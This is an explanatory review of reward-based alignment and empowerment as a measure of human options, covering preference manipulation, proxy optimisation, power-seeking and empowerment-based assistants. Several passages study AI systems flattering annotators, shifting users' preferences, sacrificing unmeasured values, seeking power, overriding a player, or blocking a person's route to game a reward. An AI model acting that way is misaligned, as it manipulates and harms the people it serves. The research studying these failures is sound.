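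Using Bob's original reward function throughout would prevent this, but it would also hold him to values he may later reject. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his reward, the system will keep him one even if he later changes his mind. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system that maximises his original reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by his new standards he loses 10 units of reward at every step.

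The numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish good influence from bad. The same model would apply if the system gave Bob piano lessons that he dreaded at first and later loved, and many people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Objective | How it judges the assistant's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's view at each moment | Can reward changing the person |
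| Final reward | By the person's view at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | By the person's view at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the view at each moment, but the AI must leave the person's development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
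| Myopic reward | By the immediate reaction alone | Less capable, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | By one view that the designers choose | Designers have to decide which view is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | By every possible view, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

They compare standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A language model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering annotators or sounding authoritative.

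Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, because the initial loss cancels the later gain. But a system that plans one step ahead may choose clickbait, which attracts people now and loses their trust later. A longer horizon makes the system account for that loss, but it also gives the system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. They proved that if the person's average evaluations are higher after the change, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal under real-time reward.

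If a person's preferences change because she has learned something, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that the assistant could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. This doesn't help when her values themselves change, or when she adapts to oppressive or addictive surroundings, because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones.

Better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows every reward function the person could have and how each would arise. They conclude that designers must choose between an overly cautious system and one that depends on contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

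### What the reward leaves out

A reward that engineers write down or learn is usually incomplete, because some things people care about are hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that optimises such a proxy. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can mean reducing others.

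One example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they reward the system for those two.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.8 each, for a total of about 17.6. At first the system does what its designers want, because revenue and engagement are low and raising them reduces the other two only slightly. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the system continues, because its reward is still rising. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total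 of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in their example, using any two attributes as the proxy eventually leads to a loss.

They also prove a general result, in which the loss can be as large as one likes. It needs four conditions:

- Utility and the use of the limited resource must both rise with every attribute, and the proxy must rise with every attribute that it mentions.
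- The agent must push its proxy as far as it can go.
- Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any given level of utility.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do the damage.

The third condition typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes harder to increase. The fourth fails in the version of the example above, where nothing falls below zero, so the loss is limited. The agent in the model also never stops optimising, so the model doesn't show that every incomplete reward does harm in practice. But when the conditions hold, a better optimisation algorithm doesn't help.

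Adding the missing attributes does not necessarily remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and still finds conditions under which the proxy leads to partial or complete catastrophe. In another example, the state that ranks highest under the proxy is the one people rank lowest. Weak optimisation has unpredictable results, but as optimisation becomes stronger, probability concentrates on the worst state. These theoretical results show that the danger is possible, but not how common it is.

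Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could leave unchanged every attribute its reward omits, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of them. Or people could keep updating the reward. In the recommender example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop or change the reward. Updating works if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the agent might sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Under some further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

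### Values without a common scale

The fourth objection concerns completeness, the first of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in the second country would decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

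A reward function can't represent values that people can't compare, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about the reward hypothesis, which can't account for such values. Engineers can't fix this problem by adding detail to the state, as they can with the two-aisle problem.

Her choice of where to live may not reveal what she prefers, although a defender of rewards might answer that it will, since she has to live somewhere. If she chooses without a ranking, she might choose differently next week. A robot that inferred a reward from her choice would treat the question as settled when she hadn't settled it, and might apply the same trade-off to other decisions.

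How much this matters depends on the assistant's job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that a single score is often adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. People are usually willing to trade quality against cost when they shop, and an assistant that only shops can't do much damage if it estimates that trade-off poorly. The paper objects to using one score across a person's whole life. A reward model trained on judgements about how well a response follows instructions learns what people want from a response, which may be a poor guide to what is good for them overall.

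Engineers could also keep several scores instead of one, such as one for freedom and one for security. An assistant could then recognise a hard choice and hand it back to the person. It would need another rule for when it has to act by itself.

### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation and contrastive preference learning still assume a reward, even though neither uses a separate reward model, so these objections apply to them too.

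In direct preference optimisation, the reward is implicit in the language model. A response's reward is τ times the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same result. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 73 per cent of the time and τ is 0.5. The Boltzmann rule then puts A's reward 1 above B's, so training must multiply the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4, to match that difference.

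Contrastive preference learning uses a different measure of what people compare. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues adds up the rewards in each clip, while this method adds up advantages. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the best the agent could do from the same state, so a negative advantage measures regret. For the woman who wants the east door, turning right at the fork has an advantage of 0 and turning left has an advantage of about −0.24. A clip's score is

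S = Σ γᵗ·A*(sₜ, aₜ)

where A* is the advantage of the action in each state. The Boltzmann rule then applies to these scores as it did to total rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* removes the separate reward model by using a form of reinforcement learning that also pays the agent for keeping some randomness in its behaviour. In that setting, the advantage of an action equals a constant times the log of its probability under the optimal policy, so the method can adjust the policy's probabilities directly. But an advantage is a difference between sums of rewards. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) makes this explicit by writing the advantage with respect to a reward model r.

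Both methods therefore put all responses or clips on a single scale, so they can't represent values that people don't rank. They also learn from judgements that annotators made at one time, which leave out whatever the annotators didn't notice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* includes both methods among those that share the limits of reward learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation would show up without a reward model, and whether a slight fall in performance in one of its experiments was an example of it.

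### Norms, values and capabilities

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A tutoring system, for example, might decline to write a student's essay even if the student wants it to, because a good tutor would decline. Such norms give the system some guidance when a person's preferences conflict, change or are incomplete. Different systems could follow different norms, so nobody would need to combine everyone's values into one score.

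Much of the proposal still has to be worked out. People disagree about what a good assistant should do, and the paper acknowledges that AI systems need better ways to reason about norms. If developers trained a system to follow norms by scoring how well each response complies, the system would still maximise a score and could exploit whatever the score failed to cover.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) discuss two other alternatives. One aims at people's values instead of their goals or preferences, but they think the AI would then need an even deeper understanding of meaning. The other aims at people's freedoms and requires a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to compile. Their own proposal is based on a person's capability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't need to know or guess which goal the person has,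 but it does need a model of how people would act if they had each goal, and of how the world responds.

Such an assistant wouldn't have to decide which of Alice's two requests reflects her true preference. It would also gain nothing directly by changing what she wants, because it counts goals whether or not she currently has them. But it would still maximise a single number, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning applies to it too. For instance, if the measure of capability left out the stress of making more decisions, the assistant might keep adding to Alice's options long after she stopped wanting more.

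## How can a person's ability to reach goals be measured without knowing the goals?

An assistant that widens a person's options needs a way to measure them without knowing what she wants. The usual measure comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which sought a single measure for any animal or robot rather than one for assistants. Sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and the paper argues that each is good because it brings more options. It also points to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players learned to value positions that left them more moves.

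Counting the available actions is too crude. The woman surrounded by crates can still try four different steps, but the crates block them all. An action can also have different results on different occasions. So Klyubin and colleagues measured how much an agent's choice of actions affects what it perceives afterwards.

### Actions as a signal

Information theory already had a suitable quantity, channel capacity. A sender puts a signal into a channel, such as a telephone line, and noise may alter it on the way. The capacity of the channel is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one. If we treat the woman's actions as the sent signal and what she perceives later as the received one, her empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

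E = max over p of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are her next n actions, S is what she perceives after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two, in bits. The rule p gives the probability of each sequence of n actions, and the maximum means we use the p that makes I largest. Later versions often replace what she perceives with the state of the world, which makes no difference if she can see everything.

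Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what she could do, regardless of what she usually does. Suppose a reliable switch opens one of two doors, and she chooses the left one nine times in ten. Her presses and the doors share only about 0.47 bits of information, which is her effective empowerment. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because she could choose each door equally often. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe the maximising rule as a way to score her situation, not as a model of her behaviour.

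Her actions also have to cause what follows. If a shutter in the storeroom closes at noon and she leaves for lunch at noon, anyone who sees her leave can tell that the shutter is closing, although she has no influence over it. Salge, Glackin and Polani's 2013 survey, *Empowerment*, therefore defines the channel by intervention, that is, by what would happen if something unconnected with the clock picked her actions. An assistant that estimates empowerment from recordings of her ordinary day could easily conclude that she controls the shutter.

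When a robot shares the room with a person, its behaviour is part of the channel between her actions and the states that follow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the robot's possible actions to find how likely each next state is, given the person's action. A robot that wanders into her path at random adds noise to the channel. A robot that reliably moves whichever crate she points at increases her empowerment, because pointing at different crates now has different results.

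### Repairing a switch or adding a door

If the two-way switch opens the wrong door 10 per cent of the time, someone who knows which side she pressed is still slightly unsure which door opened. The remaining uncertainty is

0.9·log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1·log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. With three doors and a reliable control for each, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

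| What she can control | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Two doors, switch works at random | 0 bits |
| Two doors, switch wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Two doors, reliable switch | 1 bit |
| Two doors with the 10% fault, plus a reliable third door | 1.29 bits |
| Three doors, all reliable | 1.58 bits |

An assistant can therefore raise her empowerment by repairing a control or by opening a path. If she has the faulty switch, repairing it adds 0.47 bits, while adding a third door and leaving the switch faulty adds 0.76. An assistant with time for only one job would add the door. The calculation ignores her preferences, so it favors the door even if she uses the first two doors all day, has no interest in what is behind the third, and would rather have the repair.

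A switch that always opens the wrong door also gives her a full bit of empowerment, because the definition assumes she will understand the fault and press the opposite side. For the same reason, confusing labels don't lower her empowerment, although they may make it much harder for her to open the door she wants.

### How far ahead to look, and at what

Anyone who applies the formula has to choose the horizon n and decide what counts as an outcome. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that in a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can reach. On an open floor, someone who can step in four directions or stand still could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 61 after five and 221 after ten. Her empowerment is then about 2.3, 5.9 and 7.8 bits, respectively.

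Salge and colleagues show how much the horizon matters in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 reachable cells in the worst places and 46 in the best. Over one step, only the walls right beside the agent matter, so the middle of a tiny room can score as high as the middle of a field. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, empowerment is about 6.6 bits everywhere, so it can't be used to rank places.

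An assistant with a short horizon would therefore ignore a locked door at the far end of a corridor. One with a very long horizon would treat a crate that forces the woman to take a detour as harmless, since she could still reach the same places within the horizon. The right horizon may differ from one building to another.

The choice of outcomes matters at least as much. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same outcome if only the page you end up reading counts, but different outcomes if what your hands feel counts too. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent shares a grid with a box it can push. If the agent perceives the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because it can leave the box in different places. If it perceives only its own position, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. For an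 agent that remembered every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different outcome, so the agent would be equally empowered everywhere.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to specify which parts of the state the agent seeks to control. For an assistant, a poor selection could have serious consequences. Ten indicator lights, each with its own reliable switch, give the woman 10 bits of empowerment, more than six times as much as three exits. If the selection includes the lights, the robot gets more reward for wiring them up than for clearing her way out. Engineers therefore still need some idea of what is worth controlling, although they need much less than a reward function. A different approach, based on goal-attainment capability, estimates how likely she is to reach each goal in a set of candidates.

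### Planning blind or reacting

Klyubin and colleagues assume that the agent chooses all n actions before taking the first and then carries them out whatever happens, which engineers call open-loop control. Under closed-loop control, the agent can choose each action based on what it has seen so far. Salge and colleagues used the open-loop version because it let them treat each sequence as a single action, and they expected that reacting to new observations would make little difference in most cases.

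A person's empowerment can depend on what she knows when she acts. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two buttons opens the east door and which opens the west, and a light shows the result. If a woman has to choose a button before the light comes on, her choice doesn't affect the odds of either door opening, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If she can see the light first, it is 1 bit.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in grids where the environment pushed them in a random direction after each step. In an open 6-by-6 grid, with six steps, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 2.7 different states and the closed-loop agent 5.8. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, with 25 steps, the open-loop agent reached 4.7 and the closed-loop agent 45.9. These gaps partly reflect how well each agent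 learned, not just the difference between the two definitions.

Gregor and colleagues avoid that problem in another environment, where they calculated open-loop empowerment exactly. A narrow corridor leads to an open square where some cells allow only sideways moves and others only vertical ones. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its surroundings soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Open-loop empowerment in the square was low and fell as the action sequences got longer, which would lead an agent to stay in the corridor. An agent that checked its cell before each move could cross the square safely. Gregor and colleagues compare the open-loop agent to someone who plans a walk across a city in advance and then ignores the traffic. An assistant that used the open-loop measure might steer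 people away from places that are safe for anyone who watches where they are going.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop definition. At each step, they take the information that the person's actions so far carry about the next state, given every state up to that point, and they add these amounts together:

Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The maximum is now taken over all rules that let her respond to what has happened. The result is never lower than open-loop empowerment. It also covers the whole path, not just its end, so two routes to the same door count as different outcomes.

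### Exact computation

When outcomes are certain, a computer can find empowerment by counting them. When they are not, it also has to find the best rule p. The standard method for this is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues set out for open-loop empowerment:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Score each sequence by how distinctive its results are. For sequence a, the score is d(a) = Σ p(s|a)·log₂[ p(s|a) / p(s) ], where p(s|a) is the probability of outcome s after that sequence and p(s) is its probability when the sequence is unknown.
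3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the average score stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

Suppose one button always opens the east door, while another opens the west door half the time and the east door otherwise. When both buttons are equally likely to be pressed, the first scores 0.42 bits and the second 0.21, for an average of 0.31. In the next round, the first button's probability rises to 54 per cent. The probabilities eventually settle at 60 and 40 per cent, where both buttons score 0.32. Favouring the reliable button gains her very little here, but finding the best balance is the part that needs an algorithm.

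The method is practical only for small problems because it needs a probability for every sequence. With 5 actions and 10 steps there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by five. This is wasteful, since on an open floor every sequence ends in one of only 221 cells. The number of states can also become very large. A storeroom of 100 cells has 100 states if only the woman moves, but about 376 million if it also contains four identical crates that could be anywhere. The algorithm also requires the probability of every outcome, which an assistant in a real building wouldn't have.

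Researchers found some shortcuts for computing empowerment before they turned to neural networks. Salge and colleagues describe one that keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them from where they end. For systems that move continuously, such as a robot arm, researchers often approximate the channel as linear with bell-curve noise. The channel's capacity then has a known solution, which divides limited control effort among the directions where it has the most effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses this approximation.

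### Learning to guess the actions

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced enumeration with a guessing game. Mutual information is symmetric, so instead of measuring how well actions predict outcomes, we can measure how well outcomes reveal actions. Mohamed and Rezende trained a neural network q to guess the actions from the states before and after them. The accuracy of its guesses gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

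I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A | start, S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the outcome, and the average is over actions the agent tries. The estimate is called variational because it replaces a probability that is hard to calculate with an adjustable approximation.

For the switch that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, H(A) is 1 bit if the woman presses each side equally often. A network that receives which door opened and assigns the matching side a probability of 90 per cent produces an estimate of 0.53 bits, which is the true value. An overconfident network that assigns it 99 per cent produces 0.32 bits, and one that has learned nothing and always assigns 50 per cent produces 0. Training the network to predict better therefore brings the estimate closer to the true value.

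The method alternates between training q on recent experience and shifting probability towards action sequences that q can identify from their results. Another network learns to estimate a state's empowerment directly. This network only approximates the bound, so its estimate could be too high as well as too low. The method doesn't require a model of how the world works or a list of all its states.

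Mohamed and Rezende estimated empowerment over a horizon of five actions from images of grids with up to 400 states, and compared the estimates with exact values. Empowerment was highest in the same places under both methods, and in a grid with two rooms the correlation between the estimated and exact values rounded to 1.00. The method also worked in environments where enumeration is impractical. For example, an agent that chose each action to increase its expected empowerment built a wall to keep out flowing lava. But these estimates were still open-loop.

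Gregor and colleagues adapted the guessing game to closed-loop control. They gave the agent a numbered set of policies, and a network had to guess from the agent's final position which policy it had followed. The agent earned more reward when the guess was right, so it learned policies that reliably ended in different places. In a second version, without numbered policies, the network saw where the agent ended up and guessed each action it had taken on the way. Things the agent couldn't control didn't inflate the estimates of its empowerment. Adding two objects that moved at random left its empowerment unchanged. In another test, the agent could change two handwritten digits but not the handwriting, and it achieved the equivalent of 99.5 distinguishable states, out of 100 possible digit pairs.

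Learned estimates have their own problems. Gregor and colleagues found the numbered version hard to train with neural networks. When the agent reached somewhere new, the guessing network hadn't yet learned to interpret it, so the reward was low and the agent tended to stay away. The second version was easier to train, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that its reward is biased in environments with randomness and that it can settle on suboptimal policies. Similarly, an assistant that has rarely seen a person in the loading bay could wrongly estimate that she can do little there and try to keep her out.

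### Reachable states and attainable rewards

Several related measures come from research on how to stop AI systems from causing side effects or gaining too much power. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), define how reachable a state is as

R = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps before the agent arrives there. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability of ever arriving that any policy can achieve. Relative reachability then compares the current situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. For each state, it records how much less reachable the state has become, and it averages these losses into a penalty. If the robot smashes a vase, every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable, so the penalty is large.

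Attainable utility preservation, a proposal by Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. For each one, it compares how much reward the AI could later get after a given action with how much it could get after doing nothing. The method penalizes any change, up or down, which discourages the AI from gaining ability as well as from losing it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power as its average optimal value, which is roughly how well it could do from a given state, averaged across many possible reward functions. They use this measure to study when optimal agents tend to seek power.

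Both penalties concern the AI's own abilities, which can be a poor guide to a person's. If a strong robot surrounds the woman in the storeroom with four crates, it can easily push them away again, so it loses almost no reachability. She can't move them, so her empowerment over where she stands falls to zero. Average optimal value and empowerment also began as measures of an agent's own ability. All of these measures can be applied to a person if they are calculated using the actions she can take.

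Measures of a person's ability to reach goals can disagree, even when they all concern the same person. Suppose a moving belt carries a woman through four bays, one step at a time, and stops at the last one. She can't get off or slow it down. In a second case, she walks between the same four bays at the same speed, starting from the first, and can stop where she likes.

| Measure, applied to the woman | On the belt | On foot |
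|---|---|---|
| Number of bays she can ever reach | 4 | 4 |
| Total reachability of the four bays, γ = 0.9 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Average optimal value, in reward per step over the long run | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Empowerment over three steps | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Every bay counts as reachable on the belt, because she is certain to pass through it whatever she does. A robot that put her on the belt would therefore incur no penalty for lost reachability, even if engineers had calculated reachability for her rather than for the robot. Her empowerment, however, would fall from 2 bits to 0. Counting the bays she could be in after exactly three steps would also detect this loss, since she could be in any of four on foot but only one on the belt. But that count fails when chance is involved. If a lift takes her to one of eight floors at random, the count is eight even though she cannot choose which floor she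 reaches.

The figures for average optimal value assume that each bay's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On foot, she can settle in the best of the four bays, which is worth 0.8 on average, while the belt leaves her in the last one, which is worth 0.5 on average. This measure is therefore lower when she has no control, but it isn't zero. It also depends on which reward functions engineers include and how likely they consider each one. If they gave most of the weight to rewards for being in the last bay, the belt would score almost as high as walking.

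## Did the first assistants trained to widen human options help?

The first assistants mostly helped, in small simulated tasks. In one test, 20 volunteers landed a simulated spacecraft about twice as often when the assistant's reward included a rough measure of their options as when it didn't. But some of these assistants hindered people, and whether they did could depend on how many steps ahead they looked.

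Klyubin and colleagues had proposed empowerment as a drive for an agent's own behaviour. An agent that maximises its own empowerment avoids dead ends and anything that would destroy it. To build an assistant, researchers had one agent choose actions to raise another agent's empowerment.

### Game companions and robot laws

Many video games give the player a computer-controlled companion. Designers usually write its behaviour by hand, so it often fails in situations they didn't foresee. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed a companion that chooses the action with the highest expected score on

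0.5·E(player) + 0.2·E(companion) + 0.3·E(companion → player)

The first two terms are the player's empowerment and the companion's. The third, transfer empowerment, is how much the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives, and it keeps the companion close enough to be useful. None of the terms includes the player's goals.

They tried this in a simple dungeon game where the player, the companion and the enemies take turns to move or shoot. Looking two steps ahead, the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, because a dead player has no empowerment. It also avoided blocking the player's path. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed out of a narrow corridor, where it has few moves, but the third term made it follow the player through. When enemies threatened both the player and the companion, the companion saved itself first if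 the player could survive the hit, then shot the player's attacker. If the hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself.

The researchers had to fix two problems. A character's health made no difference in the game until it reached zero, so the companion ignored injuries until the player was close to death. The researchers made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell. The companion also tended to run from the player, because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. They had it disregard any move by the player that would probably kill it. The companion therefore relied on an assumption that the player meant it no harm, though it still didn't need to know the player's goal.

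This evidence is only descriptive. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed each scene to test a duty they wanted the companion to fulfil, set the weights by experiment, and left for later work whether people enjoy playing with it. In the follow-up *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) had characters minimise the player's empowerment instead, which turned the characters into adversaries.

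Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggested similar quantities for robots that work around people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed that a robot protect people by maximising their empowerment and preserve itself by maximising its own. They proposed replacing obedience with transfer empowerment from the human to the robot, which is high when the robot responds predictably to what the person does.

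In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises her empowerment would move there. It would do this only when she is close enough to get past the laser within the next few steps, because otherwise the laser doesn't affect where she can go in that time.

Salge and Polani measured transfer empowerment in the opposite direction from the game companion. Two agents can't both have full control of the same thing, so a robot that maximises its influence on a person has a reason to take control away from her. They also warn that a short horizon favours immediate freedom over later benefits. For example, a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would register that a pollution limit restricts what people can do now, but not that it prevents damage later. They don't claim that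 the three quantities are a complete guide to ethical behaviour.

### Clearing a path without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues directly compared widening a person's options with inferring her goal. In their example, a robot that wrongly infers the person's destination opens door B when she wants door C, while a robot that maximises her empowerment opens both doors.

The assistant's reward was a general part plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight, c. In the grid with heavy blocks, the assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of the person's moves, counting the different final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. It assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring square, but it had no information about her goal or how she would pursue it.

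The table gives the results of 100 trials with a simulated human trapped in a corner by two blocks or in the centre by four. The figures in brackets are the average number of steps to the goal in successful trials.

| Assistant | Human in corner | Human in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
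| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

When the list of candidate goals was short and included the true goal, goal inference succeeded as often as empowerment and, in the centre, needed only about half as many steps. When the list was longer or left out the true goal, empowerment succeeded more often. In those cases, the step counts make goal inference look faster than it was because they exclude trials in which the human never reached the goal.

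The test also suited empowerment, because a human who is boxed in needs a block moved whatever her goal is. If she could already walk around freely, the assistant would have gained less by clearing paths at random. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. When goal inference left the human stuck beside a block that covered her goal, an assistant that switched to empowerment would have moved it away.

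### Landing a spacecraft

Estimating empowerment was too slow for training with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a cruder measure:

1. Start from the current state and simulate a sequence of random actions.
2. Record the final state.
3. Repeat this several times and compute the variance of the final states.

For a swinging pendulum, this proxy and true empowerment were both highest when the pendulum was balanced upright. But variance depends on distance as well as control. If a person can go to either of two rooms, her empowerment is 1 bit whether the rooms are 1 metre apart or 10. If she chooses each room equally often, the variance of her final position is 0.25 in the first case and 25 in the second. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance, although nobody controls them. The researchers acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is weak and about the same everywhere.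 In the grid, the proxy still led to success in at least 99 per cent of trials, but the human needed 8.79 steps from the corner and 6.71 from the centre.

They then used the proxy in Lunar Lander, a game where a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. An assistant, or copilot, could override the player's commands. It couldn't see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 actions. The researchers trained one copilot with the proxy as a bonus and one without, and first paired them with simulated pilots.

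| Simulated pilot | Landings alone | With copilot, no bonus | With copilot and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Picks a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Only steers sideways | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 rounds of practice. To save participants' time, both copilots had already trained with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions. The order varied between participants, who weren't told how the copilots differed. People landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, although it wasn't directly rewarded for stability.

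Participants also agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier, averaging 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55. They rated their own control at 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said the copilot gave them stability but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

The result still depends partly on knowing the goal. Both copilots also received reward for landing between the flags, so the study shows that the bonus helped when added to the task's own reward, not that the bonus could replace that reward. Du and colleagues also chose the weight c by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and keeping the one that worked best, 0.001. Outside a game, an engineer might have no measure like the landing rate to guide that choice.

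When c was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which prevented landing. This makes sense because the proxy measures how far the craft could move under random commands, not how many of the player's own commands get through. A landed craft has little room to move, so the bonus can work against the player's goal of landing.

### Learning from what the other agent does

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by observation instead of running a simulator. They call the agent that receives help the leader and define three measures of its choice:

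- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps under its own policy.
- Entropic choice is the uncertainty about where the leader will be after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

Unlike empowerment, these measures depend on what the leader usually does. Entropic choice equals effective empowerment when nothing happens by chance, but it can be much higher when chance plays a part. For example, the lift that goes to one of eight floors at random gives its passenger 3 bits of entropic choice but no control.

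Rewarding immediate choice can also give a robot a reason to make someone's best option worse, because people are most predictable when one option is clearly best. Suppose the woman at the fork wants the east door and chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 10. She takes the short route on the right 92 per cent of the time, so her immediate choice is about 0.41 bits. If the robot blocks that route so that both passages take ten steps, she has no reason to prefer either, so her immediate choice rises to 1 bit and the robot earns more reward for making her walk further.

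The measure often worked in practice. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it in a foraging game where two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it. A leader with a cooperative partner had 55.3 per cent of the maximum immediate choice and earned 94.3 per cent of the possible reward. With a partner that moved at random, it had 19.1 per cent of the choice and earned 4.0 per cent of the reward. An assistant trained to maximise the leader's immediate choice helped about as much as one trained on the leader's reward.

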